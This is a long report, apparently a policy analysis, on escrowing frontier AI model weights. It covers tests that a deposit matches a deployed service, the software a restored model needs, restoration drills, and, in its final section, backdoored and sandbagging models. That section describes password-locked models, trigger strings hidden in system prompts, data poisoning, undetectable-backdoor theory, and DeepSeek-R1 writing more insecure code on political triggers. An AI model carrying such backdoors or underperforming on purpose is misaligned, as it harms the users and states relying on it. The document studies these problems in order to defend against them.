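Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests keeping better records instead. It is a draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The draft lists five things that determine the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips divide the work, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes a single number. With these records, a tester can reproduce the original rounding, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, using software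 that isn't yet optimised for speed.

When outputs can be reproduced exactly, a single mismatched token shows that something differs, but the cause could be a false record or a technical fault rather than a different model. Even if every token matches, the model could still have changed in ways too small to affect any of the answers tested.

| Method | What the service must provide | Data needed | Small changes detected |
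|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Ordinary access | 250 short answers from each side | 4-bit and 8-bit weights, but with many misses |
| Cross-entropy | Ordinary access | 5 to 10 times as much as Token-DiFR for quantisation | 4-bit weights, unless the provider adjusts the temperature |
| Token-DiFR | Seed and sampling method, except at temperature zero | 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, a few thousand for 8-bit | 8-bit weights |
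| TOPLOC | Recorded fingerprints | 32 tokens | Altered prompts; 8-bit only with a thin margin |
| Activation-DiFR | Recorded fingerprints | 2 tokens for 4-bit weights, about 20 for an 8-bit cache | 8-bit KV cache |
| Exact repetition | Deterministic software or full records | One answer | Anything that changes a token |

### One product name, several models

All these tests assume that the service runs a single model. But a provider may run different versions for different customers, regions or prices, and a router may send easy requests to a smaller model. Fable 5's new safety classifier likewise passed blocked requests to an older model. Most services also add a hidden system prompt, which tells the model how to behave, and the sealed model will answer differently without it.

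The depositor should give the enclosure the system prompt, the conversation template, the sampling settings and the procedure for quantising the master file. The beneficiary could avoid subjects that trigger filters, but it should be wary of an offer to test a special access point without routers or filters, because the depositor could run the sealed model only there.

Token-level scores help when the service routes questions to different models, because they apply to single answers. With a few hundred tokens per answer, the tester could sort the service's answers into those that fit the sealed model and those that don't. If 90% fit and the rest come from a small model that handles easy questions, the deposit may be what the agreement promised. If the answers that don't fit are the best ones, the depositor has probably withheld a better model.

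Faults in the service can also cause mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being picked, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. They also report that Moonshot's Kimi K2, as served by some companies, matched its reference version by only 61% to 72% on a rough measure of tool use. Depositors should get time to find the cause of a mismatch before anyone accuses them of fraud.

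### Hiding the test among ordinary requests

A depositor that recognises the beneficiary's requests can send them to the sealed model and everyone else's to the real one. It might recognise them by the payment details, the network address or the prompts themselves. A two-sample test needs ten copies of one odd prompt, which would be easy to spot.

The safest requests to use are those that real customers made for their own purposes. The beneficiary could ask businesses and government offices in its territory to save their conversations, then choose a random sample after the service has answered. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on strangers' computers, used the same principle with TOPLOC. Checking an answer was up to 100 times as fast as producing it, and the strangers did not know which answers would be checked, so they risked a penalty on every batch. *IMMACULATE* (2026)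 likewise audits a small share of requests to find providers that secretly substitute or quantise a model.

The sampling formula for spot decryption applies here too. If 300 randomly chosen answers all fit the sealed model, the beneficiary can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the collected answers do. This assumes each check is reliable, and the result applies only to customers who saved their conversations. A depositor could still serve a weaker model to the beneficiary's whole country, so some of the customers should be in other countries.

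If a depositor objected that the beneficiary had invented the saved answers, receipts would settle the dispute. In *CommitLLM*, a protocol LambdaClass developed with the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, the provider generates answers on its normal chips and attaches a short receipt to each. The receipt commits the provider to a record of the calculation, which the provider has to open only if someone challenges the answer. The verifier then uses an ordinary processor to check the record against the committed weights, the settings and the rules for picking tokens.

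LambdaClass designed CommitLLM for open-weight models and is still developing it. In an escrow, the verifier would have to work inside the enclosure because checking requires the weights. The depositor would also have to attach receipts to its answers to all customers, because attaching them only to answers for the beneficiary's accounts would reveal which traffic was part of the test.

### When the service changes after the test

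A passed comparison links the deposit only to the model in service on the day of the test, and the depositor can replace that model the next morning. The beneficiary can check for this without opening the enclosure again. Gao and colleagues point out that earlier answers from a service can act as the reference sample, so the beneficiary can save a few hundred answers on the day of the test and compare new ones with them every week.

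A difference would show only that the service had changed, perhaps because of a new system prompt. The parties would then have to decide whether to test the deposit again. The beneficiary should make these recordings while the model is on sale, because nobody can query it once the depositor has retired it.

### Enclosures that rely on attested chips

The quickest way to build an enclosure is with chips that support confidential computing. Such a chip encrypts the data in its protected memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a private key from the manufacturer, which is called attestation. The custodians check the manufacturer's certificate and confirm that the hash matches that of the comparison program both sides have approved. They then encrypt their key shares so that only this chip can read them.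 A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the attestation has to cover all of them and the links between them.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed attestable audits on this basis in 2025. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the test, and neither sees what the other supplied. The hardware signs the score together with hashes that identify the model and the test. Their prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model used a similar arrangement.

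If the public service also ran on attested chips, a beneficiary could compare the hash of the model answering its queries with the plaintext root of the deposit, and wouldn't need statistical tests. This would link the deposit to the service most exactly, but the depositor would have to run its whole service on attested chips, and everyone would have to trust them.

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on attested chips that could defeat these protections for someone with access to the machine. A state that hosts the enclosure has that access, and it can practise on identical machines first. As host, the depositor's state might extract the signing key, run the genuine model on another computer, and sign a false statement that the answers came from the deposit. The beneficiary's state, if it were the host, might read the weights out of the chip. Attestation is still useful in a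 neutral country where guards from both sides keep anyone from touching the hardware, but on an adversary's territory a chip's signed statement should be treated as weak evidence by itself.

Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial chips even without such attacks. A manufacturer would have to resist foreign governments and its own. Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can plant a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuitry, and that such a flaw is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

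### Enclosures without a shared chip

Cankaya avoids the problem by giving each side its own computers. The design is for checking what rival states run in their AI data centres, but the part that examines secret data would suit an escrow. It works like this:

1. Three small clusters stand in the depositor's data centre. The depositor trusts one of them, the beneficiary another and a third party the last. None has a connection to the outside except through the monitored links.
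2. All data arrive as light in an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, sends the same signal to each cluster.
3. Each cluster runs the test separately.
4. The three results have to match before anything leaves.
5. The depositor's equipment converts the result to an electrical signal and back into light, and sends it on at a random time. This removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the original signal. Another splitter lets the beneficiary's cluster check that nobody has changed the result.

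The two sides need to jointly inspect only the splitters, the one-way links and the physical enclosure. These parts contain no computing logic, so inspectors can examine samples under a microscope in a laboratory. The beneficiary can trust the result because its own cluster produced it, and the depositor can see everything that leaves.

Few beneficiaries make their own AI chips, so Cankaya proposes using fast, untrusted chips for the heavy computation and a very simple trusted device to check the results. The fast chips have no access to the result the other side claims, so a rigged chip cannot repeat it. This safeguard doesn't fully work for token-level scoring, because the chips have to process the service's answer. The beneficiary could mix in answers from other models as decoys to detect a chip that gives every text a good score.

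A rigged cluster could also leak information through deliberate mismatches, each of which can pass one bit to the cluster's owner. Cankaya would therefore limit the number of mismatches. An escrow needs an especially low limit because the master key is only 256 bits long, and a beneficiary that already had the ciphertext could open the whole deposit with that key.

The custodians can avoid this risk by keeping the key out of the enclosure. If a cryptographic proof ties the ciphertext to the plaintext root, the depositor can supply the weights from its own copy, and each cluster can check them against that root before running them. The comparison would no longer test whether the custodians' shares open the deposit, so the custodians would have to test that separately.

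Attested chips are already on the market, whereas Cankaya's design is a working draft that lists unsolved problems, such as how to install and power the clusters securely. A beneficiary that needs a deposit soon will probably have to accept attested chips under joint guard.

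## What else must be deposited for the model to run

A comparison inside an enclosure can show that the sealed weights are the ones the depositor serves. But during that test, the depositor's engineers supply the software and settings and can fix whatever breaks. When the weights are released, the beneficiary has only what is in the vault, and running the weights as a service also takes software, hardware and knowledge.

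The inventory here is an inference from how developers publish open models and from the faults that appear when other companies run them.

### What belongs in the vault

| Item | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the model's input numbers and back | The model produces a string of meaningless numbers |
| Architecture code and configuration | Set the order of the calculations and their constants | Engineers have to guess, and a wrong constant may spoil only long texts |
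| Prompt format | Marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends | The model continues the user's text instead of answering it |
| Number formats and scaling factors | Turn compressed weights back into their real values | The model produces gibberish |
| Inference kernels | Do the arithmetic efficiently on one type of chip | The model runs slowly or not at all |
| Parallel layout | Assigns parts of the model to different chips | The model doesn't fit, or many chips sit idle |
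| Adapters and draft models | Add weights for special tasks; guess several tokens ahead for the main model to check | Some skills are missing, or answers take longer |
| Tool harness | Gives the model memory, web search and a place to run code | The model fails at long tasks |
| Safety filters | Screen requests and answers | Dangerous requests get through |
| Operating documents | Record settings, known faults and their remedies | Staff have to rediscover every fault |
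| Trained staff | Run and repair the system | The first serious fault stops the service |

If the weights are compressed, the deposit must also include their scaling factors, which are easy to overlook. A four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so a file of four-bit weights also stores a multiplier, the scaling factor, for each small group of weights. A stored 3 with a scaling factor of 0.02 represents a weight of 0.06. Without the factor, nobody can tell whether the 3 represents 0.06 or 6.

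A slightly wrong tokenizer may be harder to notice than a missing one. Prem AI, which sells AI deployment, warns that leaving out three settings when launching the open model Mistral Large 3 changes how the software splits text. No error appears, but the answers get worse, especially when the model has to use tools.

Published instructions for running a model are often too loose for a deposit that may stay sealed for years. Mistral AI's page for its model, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, specifies version 1.12.0 or later of vLLM, the program that runs the model. vLLM's recipe for the same model, also titled *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, specifies 0.11.0 or later. A version from 2030 would satisfy both instructions but might not load the file. The depositor should therefore seal a copy of the exact version it uses, with all the libraries the program needs.

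The launch command in Red Hat AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* fetches the program that runs the model from Red Hat's servers and lets it download files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In a crisis, the beneficiary may have lost access to both.

The beneficiary also needs the legal right to use what it decrypts. Mistral AI published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone may use the model commercially, but offering it as a service to others requires a separate licence. A ministry that ran an escrowed model for the rest of its government could face the same restriction unless the escrow agreement waived it.

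The deposit must also include any safety filters that run outside the model. Mistral AI warns that the safeguards on its own service do not automatically carry over when someone else hosts the weights (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026). Filters can also depend on other models. A full copy of the Fable 5 service would need the weights of Claude Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests. A beneficiary that holds the weights can switch off any filter, so a depositor worried about this has to rely on the safeguards it trained into the model.

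All the files should go under the same plaintext root as the weights, so that neither side can later dispute what the depositor supplied. Many of them need not be secret, so the depositor could hand over the tokenizer, the prompt format and the serving software immediately, along with an older model of the same design. The beneficiary's engineers could then practise for years before they see the escrowed weights.

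### The same weights with different software

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness gives the model its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories (compaction). Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The best run cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and about $19,000 with the other.

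OpenAI had found a similar effect in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness for a low score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this explanation.

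A beneficiary running the weights itself could read the model's reasoning and pass it back to the model, but would need to know that the developer had trained the model to work that way. If the depositor left out this information and the compaction method, the weights could be genuine but produce a much weaker assistant.

Puzzle games are a narrow test, but Moonshot AI ran into the same problem with ordinary work when other companies hosted its Kimi models. Its own service handled a benchmark of 4,000 requests by making 1,286 valid tool calls, which are structured instructions to run a search or some other program. An engineer who ran the same benchmark on a published copy of Kimi K2 got 218, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. The post traces the gap to several faults:

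- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its turn, because the setting for it did not appear where vLLM looks for permitted settings. The model often carried on with the conversation as plain text.
- vLLM turned empty messages into a small data structure, and the prompt template printed that structure into the conversation as if someone had typed it.
- Moonshot's service renames old tool calls to a standard form before the model reads them. vLLM didn't, so the model sometimes copied an unfamiliar form and vLLM then rejected the call.

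After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the tokens the model may pick. vLLM had no equivalent. Throughout, the engineer needed help from Moonshot's staff, who explained the renaming, changed the template and updated the published files. A beneficiary would have to work all this out without the depositor, so hidden steps such as the renaming belong in the operating documents.

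Even the experts who built a system can make mistakes that break it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One put stray Thai and Chinese characters in answers. Another sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.

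The third fault came from rounding. Two parts of the system used different precision and got different results for which token was most probable, so that token sometimes disappeared. Engineers patched the problem in December 2024. They removed the patch in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. A beneficiary that inherits the code without its history could easily make the same mistake, so the operating documents should explain what each workaround is for.

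Anthropic's usual tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Changes to the company's programming tool, Claude Code, caused similar trouble in spring 2026 but did not affect the model's public interface. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of tests found nothing wrong with the instruction, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

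### Fitting a trillion parameters into memory

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. Using only a small share makes the model faster to run but doesn't reduce the memory it needs. Thunder Compute explains that all the experts must stay loaded because the next token may need any of them.

At eight bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take up 1.05 TB. A common server has eight NVIDIA H200 chips with 141 GB each:

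8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

1,128 GB − 1,050 GB = 78 GB

That leaves less than 10 GB per chip for everything else, including the KV cache. As an illustration, suppose a model has 60 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token it has read. Each token then takes up about 123 kilobytes, and 78 GB holds about 630,000 tokens. Mistral Large 4 accepts texts of up to a million. The software also needs several gigabytes per chip for intermediate results, so perhaps 320,000 tokens would fit, or 64 conversations of 5,000 tokens each. (Some designs compress the cache and could hold more.)

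The choice of number format changes the sum considerably:

| Format | Size of weights | Left on eight H200s | Left on eight B200s (192 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.10 TB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8-bit | 1.05 TB | 0.08 TB | 0.49 TB |
| 4-bit, with scaling factors | about 0.59 TB | 0.54 TB | 0.95 TB |

Four-bit weights leave plenty of room but may lower quality. For Mistral Large 3, vLLM reports that performance in the four-bit NVFP4 format dropped on texts longer than 64,000 tokens, and advises using eight bits for those. It also expects slightly worse results on images, because the scaling factors were chosen mainly using text. A beneficiary that plans to read long contracts should test the format it can afford to run.

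### Serving a ministry and a country

The number of servers a beneficiary needs depends mostly on how many tokens its users request at once. These estimates are rough, and all usage figures are assumptions.

A server has to read most of the model from memory to produce one token for each of its users. Eight H200s can read about 38 TB per second, so one pass through 1.05 TB takes about 27 milliseconds. That allows at most 37 tokens per second for each user, or about 2,400 in total for 64 users, though real software might reach only 1,000 in total.

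Suppose a ministry has 5,000 staff who each make 20 requests a day, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. That is 100 million tokens a day, or about 3,500 per second over eight hours. If peak demand is twice the average, the ministry needs seven servers, plus a spare. At perhaps $350,000 and 10 kilowatts per server, the eight would draw 80 kilowatts and cost about $2.8 million, which most governments could afford.

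A country with two million such users would need 400 times as much, or about 2,800 servers, which would cost nearly $1 billion and draw 28 megawatts before cooling. A good parallel layout could greatly reduce these numbers. It spreads the experts over many servers, so each chip stores fewer of them and has memory free for many more conversations. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its eight-chip servers each averaged about 14,800 tokens per second while generating text with a somewhat smaller model. At 10,000 tokens per second per server, 280 servers would be enough. A depositor that left out the software for this layout could raise the beneficiary's hardware costs tenfold.

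Agents would raise the figures further, since an agent that spends an hour on a programming task can use hundreds of times as many tokens as a short answer.

The chips have to be in place before release, because a government that cuts off a model could cut off chip deliveries at the same time. The United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips. A beneficiary could buy the servers early and run open models on them in the meantime, which would also give its staff experience.

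### Models that depend on particular chips

A developer may have built its model for chips the beneficiary cannot get. Amazon and Google, for example, have mostly rented out their Trainium and TPU chips through their own data centres. Anthropic serves Claude on both of these and on NVIDIA's GPUs, and each needs its own optimisations. If the deposit contained only the TPU version of the software, a beneficiary with NVIDIA chips would have to write new kernels, which could take a skilled team months.

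Compressed formats cause a similar problem, because they suit particular chips and nobody can know which chips a beneficiary will own in five years. According to news.at, Mistral Large 4 comes in a compressed version for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. For Mistral Large 3, NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* recommends eight-bit weights for H200 and B200 chips and NVFP4 for the older A100 and H100.

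The depositor should include a 16-bit master copy of the weights and a plain version of the code that can run on ordinary processors, even if slowly. It should add a few hundred test inputs with the correct values after every layer. Engineers who move the model to another chip can then find the layer where their results go wrong. The master copy needs another 2.1 TB of disk, at negligible cost.

Some depositors may want the model to depend on particular chips. They could encrypt the weights so that only specified chips can decrypt them, which would let the beneficiary run the model after release but not pass it on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes hardware that could go further, with a secure processor beside each AI chip to control which other chips it communicates with, and a casing that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The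 paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

For a beneficiary, chip-bound weights last only as long as the chips. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in any year, the chance that a particular set of eight all survived five years would be:

0.95^(8 × 5) ≈ 13%

The agreement could name a hundred chips at several sites, any eight of which would be enough to run the model, or let the custodians re-encrypt the weights for replacement chips. Custodians who can re-encrypt the weights can also remove the lock that ties them to particular chips, so the depositor would have to trust them not to.

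A lock that needs approval from the manufacturer's server is worse, because the manufacturer's government could order the manufacturer to withhold approval. That would restore the dependence that escrow is meant to remove. A beneficiary should accept weights bound to specific chips only if those chips are already on its territory and have opened a test file without a network connection.

### A restoration drill

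The only way to find out whether the inventory is complete is to build the system from it. In a restoration drill, an independent team tries to do this without the depositor's help:

1. The parties agree on the tests, the pass mark and the hardware, which should be of a type the beneficiary would really have.
2. The beneficiary measures the public service on the same tests, using the same harness and settings.
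3. The custodians open the deposit with their own key shares, inside an enclosure.
4. Engineers who have never worked for the depositor build the system. They have no internet connection and cannot ask the depositor anything, but they write down every question they would have asked.
5. They check the model's values layer by layer against the recorded ones, then run the tests.
6. Both sides watch the destruction of the drives.

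The team should also set the computers' clocks forward by several years to catch any licence or security certificate that would expire before release.

Each question on the list marks a gap in the operating documents. Once the depositor has filled the gaps, a new team should repeat the drill, because the first team now knows things that may still be missing from the vault.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* illustrates how to choose the tests. Moonshot published checks for companies that host its models after finding that many of them scored well below its own service. Some had used the wrong sampling settings, and the first check is whether the host enforces the right ones. Other checks target particular components. A five-minute test of reading text in images checks whether image input works at all, and a second image test checks for errors in image preprocessing. Competition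 mathematics, with answers of up to 98,304 tokens, exposes KV cache faults and compression damage that short tests miss. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes another check, which sends the host a fixed set of requests and compares its tool calls with the official ones.

Running the full set of tests in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot has a commercial reason to make its rivals' hosting look bad, but vLLM's repairs confirm that the faults were real. The last check, a long programming test, is missing from the public release because it relies on an isolated environment that Moonshot did not publish. A deposit could easily leave out something its tests need in the same way.

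The pass mark must allow for chance. Suppose the service gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, and the restored model passes if it scores no more than three points lower. A perfect restoration would fail about 5% of the time, and a model whose true accuracy was five points lower would pass about 14% of the time. With 4,000 questions, both figures fall below 2%. The parties should also agree on a minimum speed; otherwise a model that takes an hour to answer could pass.

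The depositor will probably object that the team would learn the model's architecture and see its software. The depositor could ask for vetted engineers from a neutral country, or hold the first few drills with the older practice model. Those drills would test the staff and most of the software without risking the new weights, but they would miss any fault specific to the real deposit.

### What software and domain name escrow can teach

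Software escrow agents commonly offer four levels of checking, under various names. At the first, the agent lists the deposited files and confirms that they open. At the second, it compiles the source code into a working program. At the third, it compares that program with the one the customer uses, and at the fourth, it installs the program and tests whether it does its job. For a model, the matching steps would be checking the hashes, loading the weights, comparing its answers with those of the public service, and running the restoration drill. A software escrow agent can read everything it holds, so even the highest level mainly requires paying for engineers' time. With encrypted weights, everything beyond checking the hashes and opening samples needs an enclosure or a proof.

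Internet domain name escrow is a closer match in purpose, because it protects the public when a supplier fails. A registry keeps the database for an ending such as .org. ICANN's standard contract requires registries for most newer endings to deposit a full copy of that database every Sunday, and either the changes or another full copy on each of the other six days. The registry encrypts and signs each deposit. The escrow agent checks the signature, decrypts the files and confirms that they are complete and in the right format. It must report the result to ICANN within 24 hours, and must also report any deposit that never arrived.

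ICANN also keeps emergency operators under contract who can take over a failing registry. It first used one in December 2017, when the British registry Nominet took over .wed. A registry's deposit contains no software, but another operator can load the data into its own system because all these registries use the same file format and similar public protocols. AI developers have no such standard, so a model deposit has to contain much more. An agreed format for frontier models would make escrow considerably easier.

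The best-known failure involved RegisterFly, a registrar, which is a company that sells domain names to the public. ICANN's contract had for years required registrars to escrow customer records, but ICANN had never set up the programme. When RegisterFly collapsed in 2007, ICANN had to go to court to get the company's customer records. Some were still of little use, because customers who had paid for privacy were listed under the name of RegisterFly's privacy service. Those records would have passed a format check, since every field contained a valid name and address. ICANN started the escrow programme later that year.

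## Planted backdoors and hidden degradation

A restoration drill measures a model's performance only on the tests the parties chose. A depositor, or someone who tampered with the model's training data, could still have built in behaviour that those tests don't trigger. Confirming that the escrowed model matches the deployed one rules out some of this behaviour, but a backdoor could still be present.

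### What a match with the deployed model rules out

The simplest fault is a deposit that is worse than the deployed model, either generally or in one subject. A match between the two rules out any difference large enough for the comparison to detect. To pass with a degraded deposit, the depositor would have to sell the degraded model to its own customers.

A model may also perform below its ability under some conditions, which researchers call sandbagging. They mostly worry about models that hide dangerous abilities during safety tests. An escrow beneficiary has more to fear from a password-locked model, which performs well only when its input contains a particular string. A depositor could add that string to every request through its service's hidden system prompt. A beneficiary running the same weights without the string would then get much weaker performance than the service's customers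 did.

The comparison would miss this because the depositor also supplies the enclosure's system prompt. The parties can fix this by putting all text the service adds under the plaintext root and letting the enclosure use nothing else. The depositor's trick is inferred from laboratory models, and nobody is known to have tried it.

A backdoor's payload is the behaviour that its trigger switches on. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. After training on some doctored examples, it agrees with the wrong suggestion on nearly every prompt where a certain short phrase comes first, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88%.

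A match between the escrowed weights and the depositor's product does not rule out a backdoor, since both can contain the same one. Customers won't see its payload unless they type the trigger. Even identical hashes would show only that both copies have the backdoor or neither does.

### What a depositor would gain and risk

A depositor has little use for a backdoor while the public service is running, because it processes the beneficiary's requests on its own computers and could alter the answers directly. After release, a backdoor would be its only remaining way to influence the model. The backdoor could, for instance, make the model write insecure code for a ministry or give bad advice during a dispute between the two states.

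The depositor would have to get the trigger to a model running on someone else's computers, perhaps in a document that officials would ask the model to read. The depositor wouldn't have to deliver a trigger that the beneficiary's staff type anyway, such as the name of their ministry, but staff would also set it off while using the public service and might notice.

Planting a backdoor carries considerable risks for the depositor. To keep the escrowed weights identical to the deployed ones, it would have to leave the backdoor in a product that its own companies and government use, and anyone who discovered the trigger could turn it against them. The beneficiary could search the released weights for years. If it found a backdoor, the signed roots would prove where the file came from, and the developer would probably lose foreign customers for all its products.

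The depositor could still claim that someone else planted the backdoor. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites research by Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The paper adds that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model.

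A comparison therefore discourages backdoors even though it cannot detect them. If a depositor may seal a special version for foreigners, a backdoor in it endangers only them, but if it has to seal its real product, the backdoor puts the depositor at risk too.

### Models that write worse code for some users

Some models already behave differently depending on whom or what the prompt mentions, perhaps without anyone intending it. In 2025, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

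According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the security company combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of trigger words and ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 tests. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that about 19% of the programs were vulnerable under neutral conditions. The rate of severe flaws was 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

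The security site Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst results, because this figure comes from one very specific scenario. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to do this. It suggests emergent misalignment as an explanation, in which narrow training has unexpected effects on a model's other behavior.

The Manhattan Institute, which is campaigning for more American open models, reports a similar finding from June 2026. When Booz Allen, a US government contractor, told four Chinese coding models that the user worked for the US government, three of them wrote more vulnerable code. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%.

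CrowdStrike, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), stresses that the flaws do not appear every time and show up only in the long-run average. A tester would need about 400 programs for each prompt wording to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 19% flaw rate from a 27.2% one. A beneficiary can easily run this test through the public service, naming its own ministries in some prompts and the depositor's in others. If the deposit matches the service, the result applies to both.

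### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A tester can find effects like these by guessing which words matter. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that guessing and every other practical method can fail. The paper studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. Anyone with the company's secret key can alter a few details of an application so that the model approves it.

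A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing would. "Efficient" roughly means the computing time grows manageably as the model gets larger.

The theorem covers every classifier when the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on them. Under this assumption, the tester cannot find an input for which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Someone who could read the weights might notice an addition to the network, but still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

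A stronger theorem holds even when the tester can see the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random features. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as does much quantum-resistant encryption. For the other, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a pattern planted in random data.

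The proofs show that anyone with an efficient test for these backdoors could use it to solve the underlying mathematical problem. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no such test exists.

The stronger theorem does not cover frontier language models, whose training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive this kind of training. Nobody has shown whether a frontier model can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who has the weights. A clean test result is therefore evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the test can find.

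Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors are easier to deal with when they enter only through poisoned training data. If labelled examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. Kaneko tested two triggers that depended on a secret key in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the trigger was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

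The theorem is reassuring about outsiders who poison public data, but it does not cover writing to the weights directly or choosing the random numbers, both of which a depositor can do. The defender also needs examples of triggering inputs, which a beneficiary would not normally have before an attack.

It might be easier to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game:

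1. The attacker chooses a clean model.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the model's answer to that input, and may change its answers to at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with an ordinary input, or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can use the model's answers to other inputs to predict what a clean model would say, and raise the alarm if the actual answer differs. With unlimited computing power, its best chance of winning is about:

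1 − c·d·ε

Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers that kind of model can produce. A rarer trigger is easier to catch because it leaves more of the other answers intact. With realistic computing power, the defence works for any kind of model that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions it fails for circuits in general, and frontier models may well be flexible enough that it fails for them too. The game also doesn't let the attacker choose the trigger, whereas a real attacker would choose it.

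### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) discusses methods that clean up a model's answers without searching for a backdoor. It compares them to hand washing, which removes germs that nobody has seen.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong results for 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 40, and has the program calculate 7 + 40 = 47, then 5 − 40 = −35, then 47 + (−35) = 12. An attacker who corrupted the sum 7 + 5 gains nothing, because the program never receives it. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers almost always gives the right answer. (The numbers have to wrap around, as they do in proofs of inference, for the random number to hide the originals completely.)

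Similar methods work for a machine learning model under two conditions. The model has to be accurate on average, which the user can check with random examples. The true answers also have to follow a fairly simple rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial, or a function with a few strong Fourier components, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The user then only needs to query the model, not see its weights.

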